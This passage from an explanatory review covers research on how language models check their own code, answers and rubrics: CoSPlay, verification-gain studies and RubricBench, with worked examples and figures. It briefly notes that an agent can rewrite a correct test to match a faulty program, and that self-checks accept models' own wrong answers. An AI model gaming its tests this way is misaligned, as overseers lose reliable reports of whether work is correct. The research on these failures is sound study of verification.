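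Steps 2 and 3 use only tests that some programs pass and others fail. A test that only one or two programs pass may share their mistake, so step 2 rewrites it. A test that most programs pass is more likely to be right, so step 3 uses it to find programs that need repair. CoSPlay runs all the programs and tests again after each step. It repeats the four steps for up to five rounds and stops early if every program passes every test.

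CoSPlay then keeps the programs that pass the most tests. If several tie, it runs them on new random inputs and groups those whose outputs match. The final program normally comes from the largest group. These inputs don't need expected outputs, because CoSPlay only compares the programs with each other. If a program crashes on an input, CoSPlay treats the result as missing, and it favours groups with many successful matches.

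### One round on a small matrix

The following example uses the second-largest function, with four programs and four tests instead of 16 of each. The programs and tests are invented.

- **A** removes duplicates, sorts the list and takes the second-last value.
- **B** does the same but forgets to remove duplicates.
- **C** ignores everything after the largest value, and returns 0 if it finds no second value.
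- **D** contains a typing error and always crashes.

Test 3 has the wrong expected output. The other tests are correct.

| | Test 1: [1, 2, 3] → 2 | Test 2: [5, 5, 3] → 3 | Test 3: [4, 4, 1] → 4 | Test 4: [7] → None | Pass count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass count | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

A is the best program, but it ties with B because B's mistake lets it pass the incorrect test. Even A is flawed, because it crashes on [7], which has no second-last value.

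**Step 1** replaces D, which passes no tests. Suppose the new D removes every copy of the largest value and returns the largest remaining value. It passes tests 1 and 2, so test 2 now has a pass count of 2. The new D also crashes on [7].

**Step 2** selects test 3, which only B passes. The model receives this test and program B, then writes a new test, [2, 9, 4] → 4. A, B and D pass it, but C returns 2.

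**Step 3** selects this new test because three of the four programs pass it. The model repairs C so that it considers values after the largest one. C now passes the test, but it counts a second copy of the largest value as the second-largest, so it still fails test 2.

| After step 3 | Test 1 | Test 2 | New test 3 | Test 4 | Pass count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
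| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pass count | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | |

**Step 4** replaces tests 1 and 3, which every program passes, and test 4, which none passes. Only test 2 remains.

The round removed the wrong test and put A ahead of B, but this depended on the new version of D. If D had contained the same mistake as B, two programs would have passed the wrong test and only one would have passed test 2. Step 2 would then have rewritten test 2, which was correct, and step 3 could have used the wrong test to "repair" program A.

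The round also discarded the only test that revealed the crash on [7]. A and D give the same outputs on most lists, so they could later win the final comparison together. CoSPlay would then return a program that crashes on any list with only one distinct value.

### Tests that no program passes

Hu and colleagues recognise this danger when they explain step 1, writing that a test no program passes may be "a valid hard probe that exposes a shared bug" and that deleting it could lose useful information. Yet step 4 replaces such tests, on the grounds that they are more likely to be faulty.

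On average, the results support replacing tests that no program passed. In a trial that kept these tests, only 38.9% of the final tests were correct, compared with 78.7% for the full method, and the accuracy of the selected programs fell from 36.7% to 32.3%. Most of the tests that no program passed were evidently wrong.

Keeping a correct test that every program fails wouldn't have helped CoSPlay much. Step 3 uses only tests that at least one program passes, and a test that they all fail doesn't change their ranking. It could show that none of the programs is good enough, but CoSPlay has no way to act on that.

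### Better tests, and programs that are still mostly wrong

Hu and colleagues tested CoSPlay with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,345 problems from four benchmarks. The first figure in each pair comes from writing 16 programs and 16 tests directly, and the second from CoSPlay.

| Benchmark | Correct tests (%) | Correct programs, on average (%) | Correct selected programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
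| LiveBench | 9.0 → 66.7 | 33.1 → 38.8 | 36.2 → 49.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.4 → 77.0 | 27.0 → 33.2 | 31.2 → 43.4 |
| CodeContests | 21.3 → 74.4 | 21.5 → 26.0 | 24.1 → 34.6 |
| CodeForces | 12.9 → 85.0 | 5.0 → 6.8 | 7.1 → 16.8 |
| All problems | 14.6 → 78.3 | 19.0 → 23.3 | 22.1 → 33.2 |

CoSPlay raised the share of selected programs that were correct by half, but about two thirds were still wrong. The gap between test accuracy and program accuracy was largest on CodeForces, where 85% of the tests were correct but only 17% of the selected programs were. A test counts as correct if its expected output is right, even if wrong programs also pass it. Step 4 probably widens the gap because it removes hard, correct tests that none of the model's programs can pass.

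Most of the improvement came from choosing better among the programs. When Hu and colleagues used CoSPlay's tests to choose among programs the model had written directly, accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.9%, close to the full method's 33.2%. CodeT's scoring rule, applied to the original programs and tests, reached only 22.9%, because so few of those tests were correct that a better way of counting agreement made little difference.

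### What each part adds

Hu and colleagues measured each part's contribution on three samples of 200 problems, so the figures below differ slightly from those for the full benchmarks. Each row adds one part to the row above it.

| Version | Correct tests (%) | Correct programs, on average (%) | Correct selected programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs and tests written directly | 12.5 | 22.7 | 26.5 |
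| With plans and likely mistakes | 37.2 | 19.7 | 30.2 |
| With agreement on expected outputs | 55.7 | 19.9 | 33.0 |
| With repair rounds | 78.7 | 26.5 | 36.7 |

Planning made the average program slightly worse but the selected program better, because it greatly improved the tests. The repair rounds also depended on planning. Without plans and lists of likely mistakes, the rest of the method reached only 30.3%.

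Removing a single repair step usually had a smaller effect. Accuracy was 35.0% without step 2 and 35.8% without step 3. With about 600 problems in total, differences of one or two points could be due to chance. Keeping the tests that every program passed raised the share of correct tests to 83.9%, but accuracy fell to 34.3% because these usually correct tests took up places that more demanding tests could have filled.

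The final comparison of outputs, which only breaks ties, raised accuracy from 36.7% to 37.2%.

### What the improvement costs

CoSPlay generated an average of about 682,000 tokens per problem, 28 times as many as directly writing 16 programs and 16 tests. The table gives figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same samples of problems. SFS is an earlier method that searches for better programs using six generated tests.

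| Method | Tokens per problem | Correct selected programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 programs and 16 tests | 24,000 | 26.5 |
| 256 programs and 256 tests | 745,000 | 22.5 |
| SFS, shortest search | 18,000 | 31.0 |
| SFS, longest search | 51,000 | 32.0 |
| CoSPlay without agreement on outputs or test updates | 90,000 | 32.5 |
| CoSPlay without agreement on outputs | 244,000 | 34.2 |
| CoSPlay | 682,000 | 37.2 |

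Writing 256 programs and tests took more computation than CoSPlay and gave worse results than writing 16 of each, so extra computation doesn't help by itself when most of the tests are wrong. The larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote correct tests more often, and increasing the number of programs and tests from 16 to 256 raised its accuracy from 36.8% to 40.3%.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that CoSPlay beats other methods that use similar amounts of compute. But the shortest SFS search achieved 31.0% with about one fortieth of the tokens. Whether another 6 points justify the extra tokens depends on how much harm a wrong program would do.

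### Trained and stronger models

With CoSPlay, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model reached a selection accuracy of 33.2%, compared with 32.9% for CURE's trained version. The difference is about the same size as the variation between runs, which was a few tenths of a point for each method. CURE used trusted tests for 4,500 problems during training, while CoSPlay requires extra computation for every new problem. Applying CoSPlay to the same CURE model raised its accuracy to 38.6%.

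With the 14-billion-parameter CURE model, selection improved from 41.8% to 46.2% even though the share of correct tests fell from 82.4% to 80.1%. Much of the gain is explained by the programs' average accuracy, which rose from 30.1% to 36.0%. The tests may also have become more useful despite being less accurate. CURE's tests often repeated the same inputs, and Hu and colleagues found that CoSPlay made them more varied. But when they used the tests to choose among a fixed set of programs, the result rose only from 33.6% to 34.1%.

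Stronger models gained less on average. On the 200-problem samples, CoSPlay raised selection accuracy from 65.7% to 68.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 53.8% to 55.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek's improvement came mostly on CodeForces, the hardest benchmark, where accuracy rose from 39.3% to 50.0%. On LiveBench, CoSPlay lowered Gemini's accuracy from 68.0% to 66.0%. It also lowered DeepSeek's, from 77.3% to 76.0% in the results table but from 85.1% to 78.4% in the accompanying text.

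Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can be too strong or too weak to benefit from CoSPlay. If its programs and tests are already good, replacing some of them mostly adds random variation. If they are too poor, a high pass count no longer indicates a correct program. One 7-billion-parameter model, Absolute-Zero, scored slightly lower on CodeForces with CoSPlay (10.0%) than without it (11.3%).

### Choosing a program without accepting it

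CoSPlay's published algorithm has no way to reject every program. If they all fail every test, they tie at zero passes, and the algorithm still picks one by comparing their outputs.

In these experiments, programs that passed more tests were more often correct, as were programs in larger groups with matching outputs. The system already collects both numbers, so a developer could reject any program whose pass count or group size fell below a cut-off. Hu and colleagues describe group size as an estimate of confidence in the final choice, but they don't test a cut-off or report how many wrong programs it would let through.

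In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the model decides when to stop. The agent writes tests, then a program, and can revise either when a test fails. When all the tests pass, a prompt suggests adding or strengthening tests, but the agent can finish if it is confident that the program is correct. Because the agent can revise its tests, it can correct a faulty one, but it can also change a correct test to match a faulty program.

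## When agreement with a self-generated check is evidence

A wrong program can pass a test that is too easy or that contains the same mistake. Passing a test is therefore evidence that a program is correct only if correct programs pass more often than wrong ones, which isn't guaranteed when one model writes both the programs and the tests.

CoSPlay relies on pass counts throughout, and Hu and colleagues work out when a program with a higher count should be more likely to be correct.

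### The share of correct tests that a pass count needs

The calculation uses three quantities:

- $t$ is the share of the generated tests that are correct, meaning that they have the right expected output.
- $e_1$ is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- $e_2$ is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test.

A correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one, so its chance of passing a randomly chosen test is $t$. A wrong program's chance is $e_1 t + e_2(1-t)$, which adds its passes on correct tests to its passes on incorrect ones. Correct programs therefore pass more often when

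$$t > e_1 t + e_2(1-t), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad t > \frac{e_2}{1-e_1+e_2}.$$

Suppose wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests ($e_1 = 0.4$). If they pass 10% of the incorrect tests ($e_2 = 0.1$), the threshold is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. If they pass 40% of the incorrect tests ($e_2 = 0.4$), it is 0.4/1.0, or 40%. These values of $e_1$ and $e_2$ are invented, but when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote tests directly, a measured 14.6% of them were correct. That share is barely above the first threshold and far below the second, so the same tests could be almost useless or badly misleading, depending on how often wrong programs match wrong expected outputs.

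If wrong programs never passed incorrect tests, $e_2$ would be 0 and any share of correct tests would be enough. The required share rises as programs and tests contain more of the same mistakes.

Judging tests by the programs that pass them is easier. If $c$ is the share of programs that are correct, correct tests have higher pass counts on average when

$$c > \frac{e_2-e_1}{1+e_2-e_1}.$$

If wrong programs pass correct tests at least as often as they pass incorrect tests, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and any share of correct programs is enough. Hu and colleagues expect this condition to hold for any usable model, because a wrong program passes an incorrect test only when both contain the same specific mistake.

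A pass count of zero can be informative even when most tests are wrong. If 14.6% of tests are correct and their errors are independent, a set of 16 contains at least one correct test about 92% of the time. When it does, a program that fails all 16 has failed a correct test and must be wrong.

### How each extra pass changes the odds

Hu and colleagues also prove that the odds of a program being correct change exponentially with its pass count. The odds are the chance that the program is correct divided by the chance that it is incorrect, so an 80% chance of being correct gives odds of 4.

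Let $q_1$ be the chance that a correct program passes a randomly chosen test, which is $t$, and let $q_0$ be the chance that a wrong program does. For a program that passes $s$ of $n$ tests, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds}(s) = \frac{c}{1-c}\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n} r^{s}, \qquad r = \frac{q_1(1-q_0)}{q_0(1-q_1)}.$$

The first factor is the odds before any tests run. The second is the same for every program, since each is run on $n$ tests. Only $r^s$ depends on the pass count, so each extra pass multiplies the odds by $r$. A higher count is therefore evidence that a program is correct if correct programs pass more often than wrong ones ($r > 1$), and evidence against it if they pass less often ($r < 1$).

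The table gives $r$ for the two illustrative cases, with $e_1$ still at 0.4. The second row uses CoSPlay's test accuracy just before its repair rounds.

| Share of tests that are correct | $r$ if $e_2 = 0.1$ | $r$ if $e_2 = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6% | 1.02 | 0.26 |
| 55.7% | 3.45 | 1.89 |

In the top left case, the odds that a program is correct are only a third higher if it passes all 16 tests than if it passes none. In the top right case, passing three more tests cuts the odds to about one sixtieth, so choosing the program with the most passes would favor incorrect programs.

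With better tests, small differences in the number passed matter a great deal. In the bottom left case, if 20% of programs are correct, a program that passes 6 of 16 tests has a 12% chance of being correct, and one that passes 9 has an 85% chance. As the number of tests grows very large, a program that passes more than about 41% of them is almost certain to be correct, and one that passes fewer is almost certain to be wrong.

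More tests didn't reliably help in practice. Going from 16 to 256 programs and tests improved the results of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which wrote correct tests 32.4% of the time across the full benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model's results rose and fell, and ended no better than a single program chosen without tests. Both patterns fit the theorem if the smaller model's tests were close to the threshold on many problems. The extra tests could also have repeated the same mistakes, and so added less evidence than the formula assumes.

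### When programs and tests share a misreading

The proof assumes that the model produces programs and tests independently, and that a program's results on different tests are independent once we know whether the program is correct. The proof covers only the initial programs and tests, before any repairs. After CoSPlay rewrites a program to pass a particular test, that pass is no longer independent evidence.

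Even at the start, the same model writes both the programs and the tests from the same task description. CoSPlay also uses likely mistakes from the program plans to guide half of the test inputs.

In an invented example, the task is again to return the second-largest distinct value in a list, and the model often overlooks the word "distinct". Of its 16 programs, eight count duplicates separately, five are correct, and three crash on any list with a repeated value. Ten of its 16 tests also count duplicates separately in their expected outputs.

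| Type of test | Number of tests | 8 programs that count duplicates | 5 correct programs | 3 programs that crash on repeats | Programs that pass each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, such as [4, 4, 1] → 4 | 10 | Pass | Fail | Fail | 8 |
| Correct, such as [5, 5, 3] → 3 | 2 | Fail | Pass | Fail | 5 |
| Correct, such as [1, 2, 3] → 2 | 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 16 |
| **Tests passed, out of 16** | | **14** | **6** | **4** | |

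The eight programs with the misreading pass 14 tests each, and the five correct ones pass six each. CodeT widens the gap by multiplying the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, which gives the misreading a score of 112 and the correct reading a score of 30.

The condition derived above is not met here, though only someone who knew the right answers could check it. The 11 wrong programs pass two thirds of the correct tests and 73% of the incorrect ones, so about 69% of the tests would have to be correct to reach the threshold. Only 6 of the 16 tests, or 37.5%, are correct.

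Solving each test input several times removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but it wouldn't remove the wrong tests if the model overlooks the word "distinct" every time. Repetition raises the share of correct tests, though the wrong ones that remain are more likely to contain mistakes that the programs share.

The correct tests have a higher average pass count than the wrong ones, about 12 compared with 8, but that average depends on the four easy tests. The two tests that would expose the misreading have the lowest count of all, so CoSPlay's next repair step would rewrite one of them.

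The final comparison of outputs fails in the same way. The eight programs tie for the highest pass count, and since they all compute the same wrong function, they match on every new input. Comparing all 16 programs would still produce a wrong group of eight and a correct group of at most five.

Hu and colleagues offer a proof that the largest matching group will be correct, given enough programs and random inputs. The proof requires a limit on how often any wrong program returns one particular value, which the eight programs can meet because their output changes with the list. It then shows that a wrong program is unlikely to produce a particular series of wrong outputs fixed in advance. But the eight programs only have to match one another, which they do on every input. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a shared misreading, and running more inputs won't break up the group.

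### Models that accept their own mistakes

A judge that reads an answer can repeat the answer's mistakes, just as a test can. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions from nine sets covering mathematics, logic puzzles, factual knowledge and other subjects. They then judged whether their own answers were correct, along with those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families.

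Lu and colleagues measure a checker's benefit by its "verifier gain", the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the generator's original accuracy. If a generator is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. To test the measure, they paired 12 generators with 12 checkers and let each generator try until the checker accepted an answer, up to ten times. The predicted gains closely tracked the actual ones.

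Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer of the wrong answers from other families. A model can therefore become a better checker in general while getting worse at checking its own work.

This is partly because some models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions.

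That doesn't explain what happened when one model checked another. Across 132 pairs of different models, checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the generator's. Lu and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing numerical representations of the solutions' meaning. A second measure, based on how predictable the generator's text was to the checker, gave a similar result. Neither comparison holds the generator's ability constant, so some of the effect could come from capable models writing similar solutions whose errors are hard for any checker to spot.

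In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations more directly. They studied six models that answer questions about medical images, using five datasets. When each model judged its own answers in a new conversation, it accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

This figure alone could mean that the models accept almost anything. Jin and colleagues therefore had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how convincing each model's errors were to checkers in general, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the checker had written it. A checker that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at the lower ratio and 90% at the higher one.

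When the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of the cases they had first got wrong. A second answer from the same model is therefore weak confirmation of the first, even if the model hasn't seen it.

Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had a model identify a visual detail that would distinguish its original answer from an alternative. A fresh copy of the model described that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule used the description to keep or withdraw the earlier acceptance. This overturned 23.9% of the mistaken acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. A model can sometimes catch its own mistakes if the check makes it look at different evidence, but this check missed about three quarters of the mistaken acceptances.

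The models in this study were small, and medical images are an especially hard case. Five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones, so the 71.0% figure shouldn't be applied to other tasks. The models' preference for their own errors is a stronger finding, because each checker judged its own and other models' answers from the same datasets.

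### Errors that are hard for any model to catch

A mistake can also pass a check because it is hard to spot, whichever model made it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Stronger generators made fewer mistakes, but checkers were much less likely to catch the ones they made. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

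Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same company, so some of this difference may reflect tendencies they share. But the pattern held for nearly all the checkers in all three subjects. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while strong models' wrong answers tend to follow consistently from an early mistake. A checker that looks for inconsistencies will find the weak models' errors more easily.

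At these rejection rates, a check can be nearly worthless for a strong generator. Suppose the weaker model is right 50% of the time, the stronger one is right 80% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of correct answers from either. Accepted answers would then be about 75% accurate for the weaker model, a gain of 25 points, but about 82% accurate for the stronger one, a gain of only 2 points.

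Using a more capable checker didn't overcome this. With strong generators, GPT-4o as the checker improved results only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o helped most with weaker generators. On one set of 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

A checker can accept a wrong answer because it shares the generator's mistake, but it can also reject a correct answer because of a mistake of its own. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. On the harder problems, 39.1% of the false rejections examined contained a mistake in the checker's own solution.

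*Hard2Verify* found similar effects in more capable models. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, then checked their own and each other's work.

All three checkers caught errors most easily in solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at solving these problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble catching errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's difficulty with its own errors may not come only from a preference for its own reasoning, since at least some of those errors were also hard for another company's model to catch.

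Gemini also accepted more of its own *correct* steps (92.9%) than of the correct steps in GPT-5's solutions (85.1%). Familiar reasoning may make it easier for a checker to recognise a correct argument but harder to notice a wrong one. A model checking its own work would then make fewer false rejections but more false acceptances.

### How often wrong programs agree

In the invented case, eight programs make the same mistake. Hu and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is unusual on their benchmarks. When they grouped programs by output, most wrong programs were in groups of one or two, while correct programs were concentrated in large groups, so larger groups were more often correct.

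Pass counts were also linked to correctness before the repair rounds. But by then, CoSPlay's planning and repeated solving had already made more than half of the tests correct, so those measurements don't show that pass counts work equally well with the original tests, most of which were wrong.

The measurements also combine many problems. On an easy problem, most programs are correct and match one another, while on a hard one most are wrong in different ways. Group size could therefore correlate with correctness across the benchmark even if it didn't help to choose between programs for the same problem.

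The selection results give more direct evidence because selection always compares programs for the same problem. Although most of the directly written tests were wrong, programs selected by pass count were correct slightly more often than average (22.1% compared with 19.0%). This suggests that wrong programs seldom passed incorrect tests, as Hu and colleagues expected.

Breaking ties by group size helped most where correct programs were common. On LiveBench, where a third of the directly written programs were correct, it raised selection accuracy from 36.2% to 42.7%. On CodeForces, where 5.0% were correct, accuracy stayed at 7.1%. At that rate, 16 programs include fewer than one correct program on average, so correct programs rarely form a group, and any large group is likely to share a mistake.

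These benchmarks also consist mainly of competition problems, which people write carefully so that each input has a definite answer. Everyday requests are often less precise, which gives the model more opportunities to make the same wrong assumption in both its programs and its tests. The rate of shared mistakes may therefore be higher on everyday requests than the low rate found on competition problems.

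### Using a different model for the check

In Lu and colleagues' study, checkers from another family helped more than checkers from the generator's own family. The pass-count condition shows why using a different model could also help with writing tests. Suppose a second model writes the tests for the second-largest function, and again only 6 of 16 are correct, but the ten wrong tests contain varied mistakes and each wrong program passes only one of them. The threshold falls from 69% to about 23%, which is below the 37.5% of tests that are correct. The correct programs still pass six tests each, while the wrong ones now pass five.

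The correct programs come out ahead by one test. The second model is no better at writing tests than the first, and it helps only because it makes different mistakes. If its tests also ignored the word "distinct", the result would be as bad as before.

Models with different names can still make the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues' study counts its "DeepSeek" models as a separate family, although they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. In its analysis of training effects, it also counts the original and further-trained versions of a model as separate families. Some of its cross-family pairs are therefore closely related, so the study may understate the benefit of an independent checker. Even among cross-family pairs, checkers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were similar. A developer can compare how two models answer the same questions before relying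 on one to check the other.

Lu and colleagues found that the benefit was larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on specialist knowledge, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the generator.

A second model also can't resolve an ambiguity in the request. If the user had asked only for "the second-largest value", two unrelated models might both count duplicates, and their agreement would be no evidence of what the user wanted.

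## What a model leaves out when it writes its own criteria

A rubric can reveal a failure only on a requirement it includes. Suppose a user asks for a two-hour walking tour of a hilly old town for a group of elderly visitors. The model plans the tour and writes its own rubric, which covers the tour's length, the area, the history of each stop, public toilets and headings. A judge could apply all five criteria correctly and still accept a plan that climbs 300 steps without a pause, with a perfect score, because no criterion covers steps or rest.

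*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a walking tour for the elderly, which implicitly requires rest breaks and accessible routes. If a model omits these requirements from its criteria, they in effect have a weight of 0 in a weighted sum, and a veto can't enforce them because it applies only to listed items. Using a different model as the judge can reduce shared errors in verdicts, but that model would receive the same incomplete list.

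Rubrics written by people have gaps too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of research on rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some way of valuing answers that has no correlation with the rubric's scores. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice, or whether models leave out more than people do.

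### Criteria from people and criteria from models

RubricBench measures the difference using 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, each pair labelled with the answer that people preferred. About a third of the requests are general chat, and the rest cover coding, science and mathematics, instruction-following and safety.

Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs of answers that were hard to judge for at least one of three reasons. The request might combine several requirements, some of them unstated. The worse answer might look better, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long or had neater formatting. Or faulty reasoning might be hard to notice because the conclusion was correct.

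Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and kept only the criteria that both supported. Most of the final rubrics have four to six items.

Each judge model picked one answer from each pair as the better one under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request alone, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often its choice matched the human label.

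| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) | Human minus own (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

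The gap averages about 26 points, close to the 27 that Zhang and colleagues give as their main result. It is nearly as large for the strongest judges as for the weakest. All seven judges did better with their own rubric than with none. DeepSeek gained 19 points, but the other six gained between 1.6 and 6.5.

People also did worse with model-written criteria. On a random sample of 100 pairs, two human evaluators chose the right answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same sample. The evaluators were better than Gemini at applying rubrics, but that didn't make up for the faults in Gemini's rubrics.

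These figures exaggerate how badly judges do on ordinary answers. Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because in so many of the pairs the worse answer looks better. This selection of pairs may also affect the size of the gap. The human criteria also had more preparation, including spot checks against other models' answers.

### What the missing criteria were

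In one of the pairs, a user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB and "handle all the cases". No program could do this completely. The human-written rubric required the answer to admit that and to state which queries it would support. The model's rubric required the code to handle every case and added demands of its own, such as a particular software library. It therefore favoured an answer that falsely claimed to be complete over one that explained the limits.

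Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

In both cases, the model turned the request into a list of things to deliver and left out whether an answer should deliver them. This explains the results on safety, where the right answer is often a refusal. The model's rubric for a graphic description of a real celebrity's headless body required vivid detail and had no item about refusing. A refusal would fail almost every item on such a rubric.

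On the safety pairs, judges were right 25% to 39% of the time with model-written rubrics, depending on the judge and the method of writing the rubric, and 89% to 95% of the time with human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues summarize the model-written rubric results as 25% to 30%, but that range fits only the runs with Gemini-3-Flash. Safety makes up 7% of the benchmark, or about 80 pairs, so each figure is imprecise, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

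### Counting missing and extra criteria

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of rubric item by item. Suppose people wrote $M$ criteria for a request, and $H$ of them match at least one of the model's. The model wrote $K$ criteria, and $U$ of those match none of the human ones. Then

$$\text{rubric recall} = \frac{H}{M}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{U}{K}.$$

For the walking tour, the two rubrics might look like this:

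| Criteria from people | Criteria from the model |
|---|---|
| Lasts no more than two hours | Lasts no more than two hours |
| Stays within the old town | Stays within the old town |
| Includes places to sit and rest | Describes the history of each stop |
| Avoids steps and steep streets | Says where to find public toilets |
| | Uses a heading for each stop |

Two of the four human criteria match one of the model's, so rubric recall is 50%. Three of the model's five criteria match no human criterion, so the hallucination rate is 60%.

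Five published methods for generating rubrics gave similar figures on RubricBench.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Rubric recall (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 |

The longest rubrics had about three times as many items as a typical human rubric but still missed about half of the human criteria. CheckEval had the highest recall, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the general criteria that people supply at the start.

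"Hallucination" is a misleading name for the second measure because it can include sensible criteria. Elderly visitors would probably want to know where the toilets are, but that item counts as hallucinated because either no annotator wrote it or the reviewer removed it. The matching is also strict, so "the route suits older people" would be too broad to match "avoids steps and steep streets". A language model decided the matches, and people agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

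A separate rating suggests that most of the extra criteria were relevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how necessary each criterion was to the request. It gave the lowest score, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones. The 17.9% figure is far below the hallucination rates in the table. But a relevant extra criterion can still do harm if it counts as much as an essential one.

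Recall alone doesn't determine how useful a rubric is. DeepSeek-v3.2, used as the judge, chose correctly on 57.8% of the pairs with OpenRubric and 53.8% with CheckEval, although CheckEval recovered more of the human criteria. Similarly, when Dhole fine-tuned a model on human rubrics, its rubrics were worded much like the human ones but were less useful for judging answers than rubrics written after seeing examples from similar questions.

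### More computation, and the limit with human criteria

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, writing more rubrics didn't recover the criteria that models had left out, which suggests that the omissions weren't only due to chance. When GPT-4o-mini went from 4 sampled rubrics to 32, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by about one point or less.

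More human criteria helped. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two drawn at random and 85.3% with eight. Even two human criteria gave a higher score than any number of criteria written by the model.

No judge got much above 85% even with the full human rubric. Some of the remaining errors came from judges treating an essential item as optional. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, then chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, both answers failed the requirement to name a real NFL quarterback, and the judge picked the one that met more of the other items. Rejecting any answer that failed an essential item would have ruled out the incomplete code in the first case and both answers in the second.

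Sometimes the rubric gave the judge no basis for choosing between two answers. For example, both answers to a question about drinking water met every item, so the judge made up another reason to prefer one. Human evaluators scored 92% on the sample, which suggests that Gemini could avoid perhaps half of its errors there by using the same rubrics better.

### Can a self-written rubric be worse than none?

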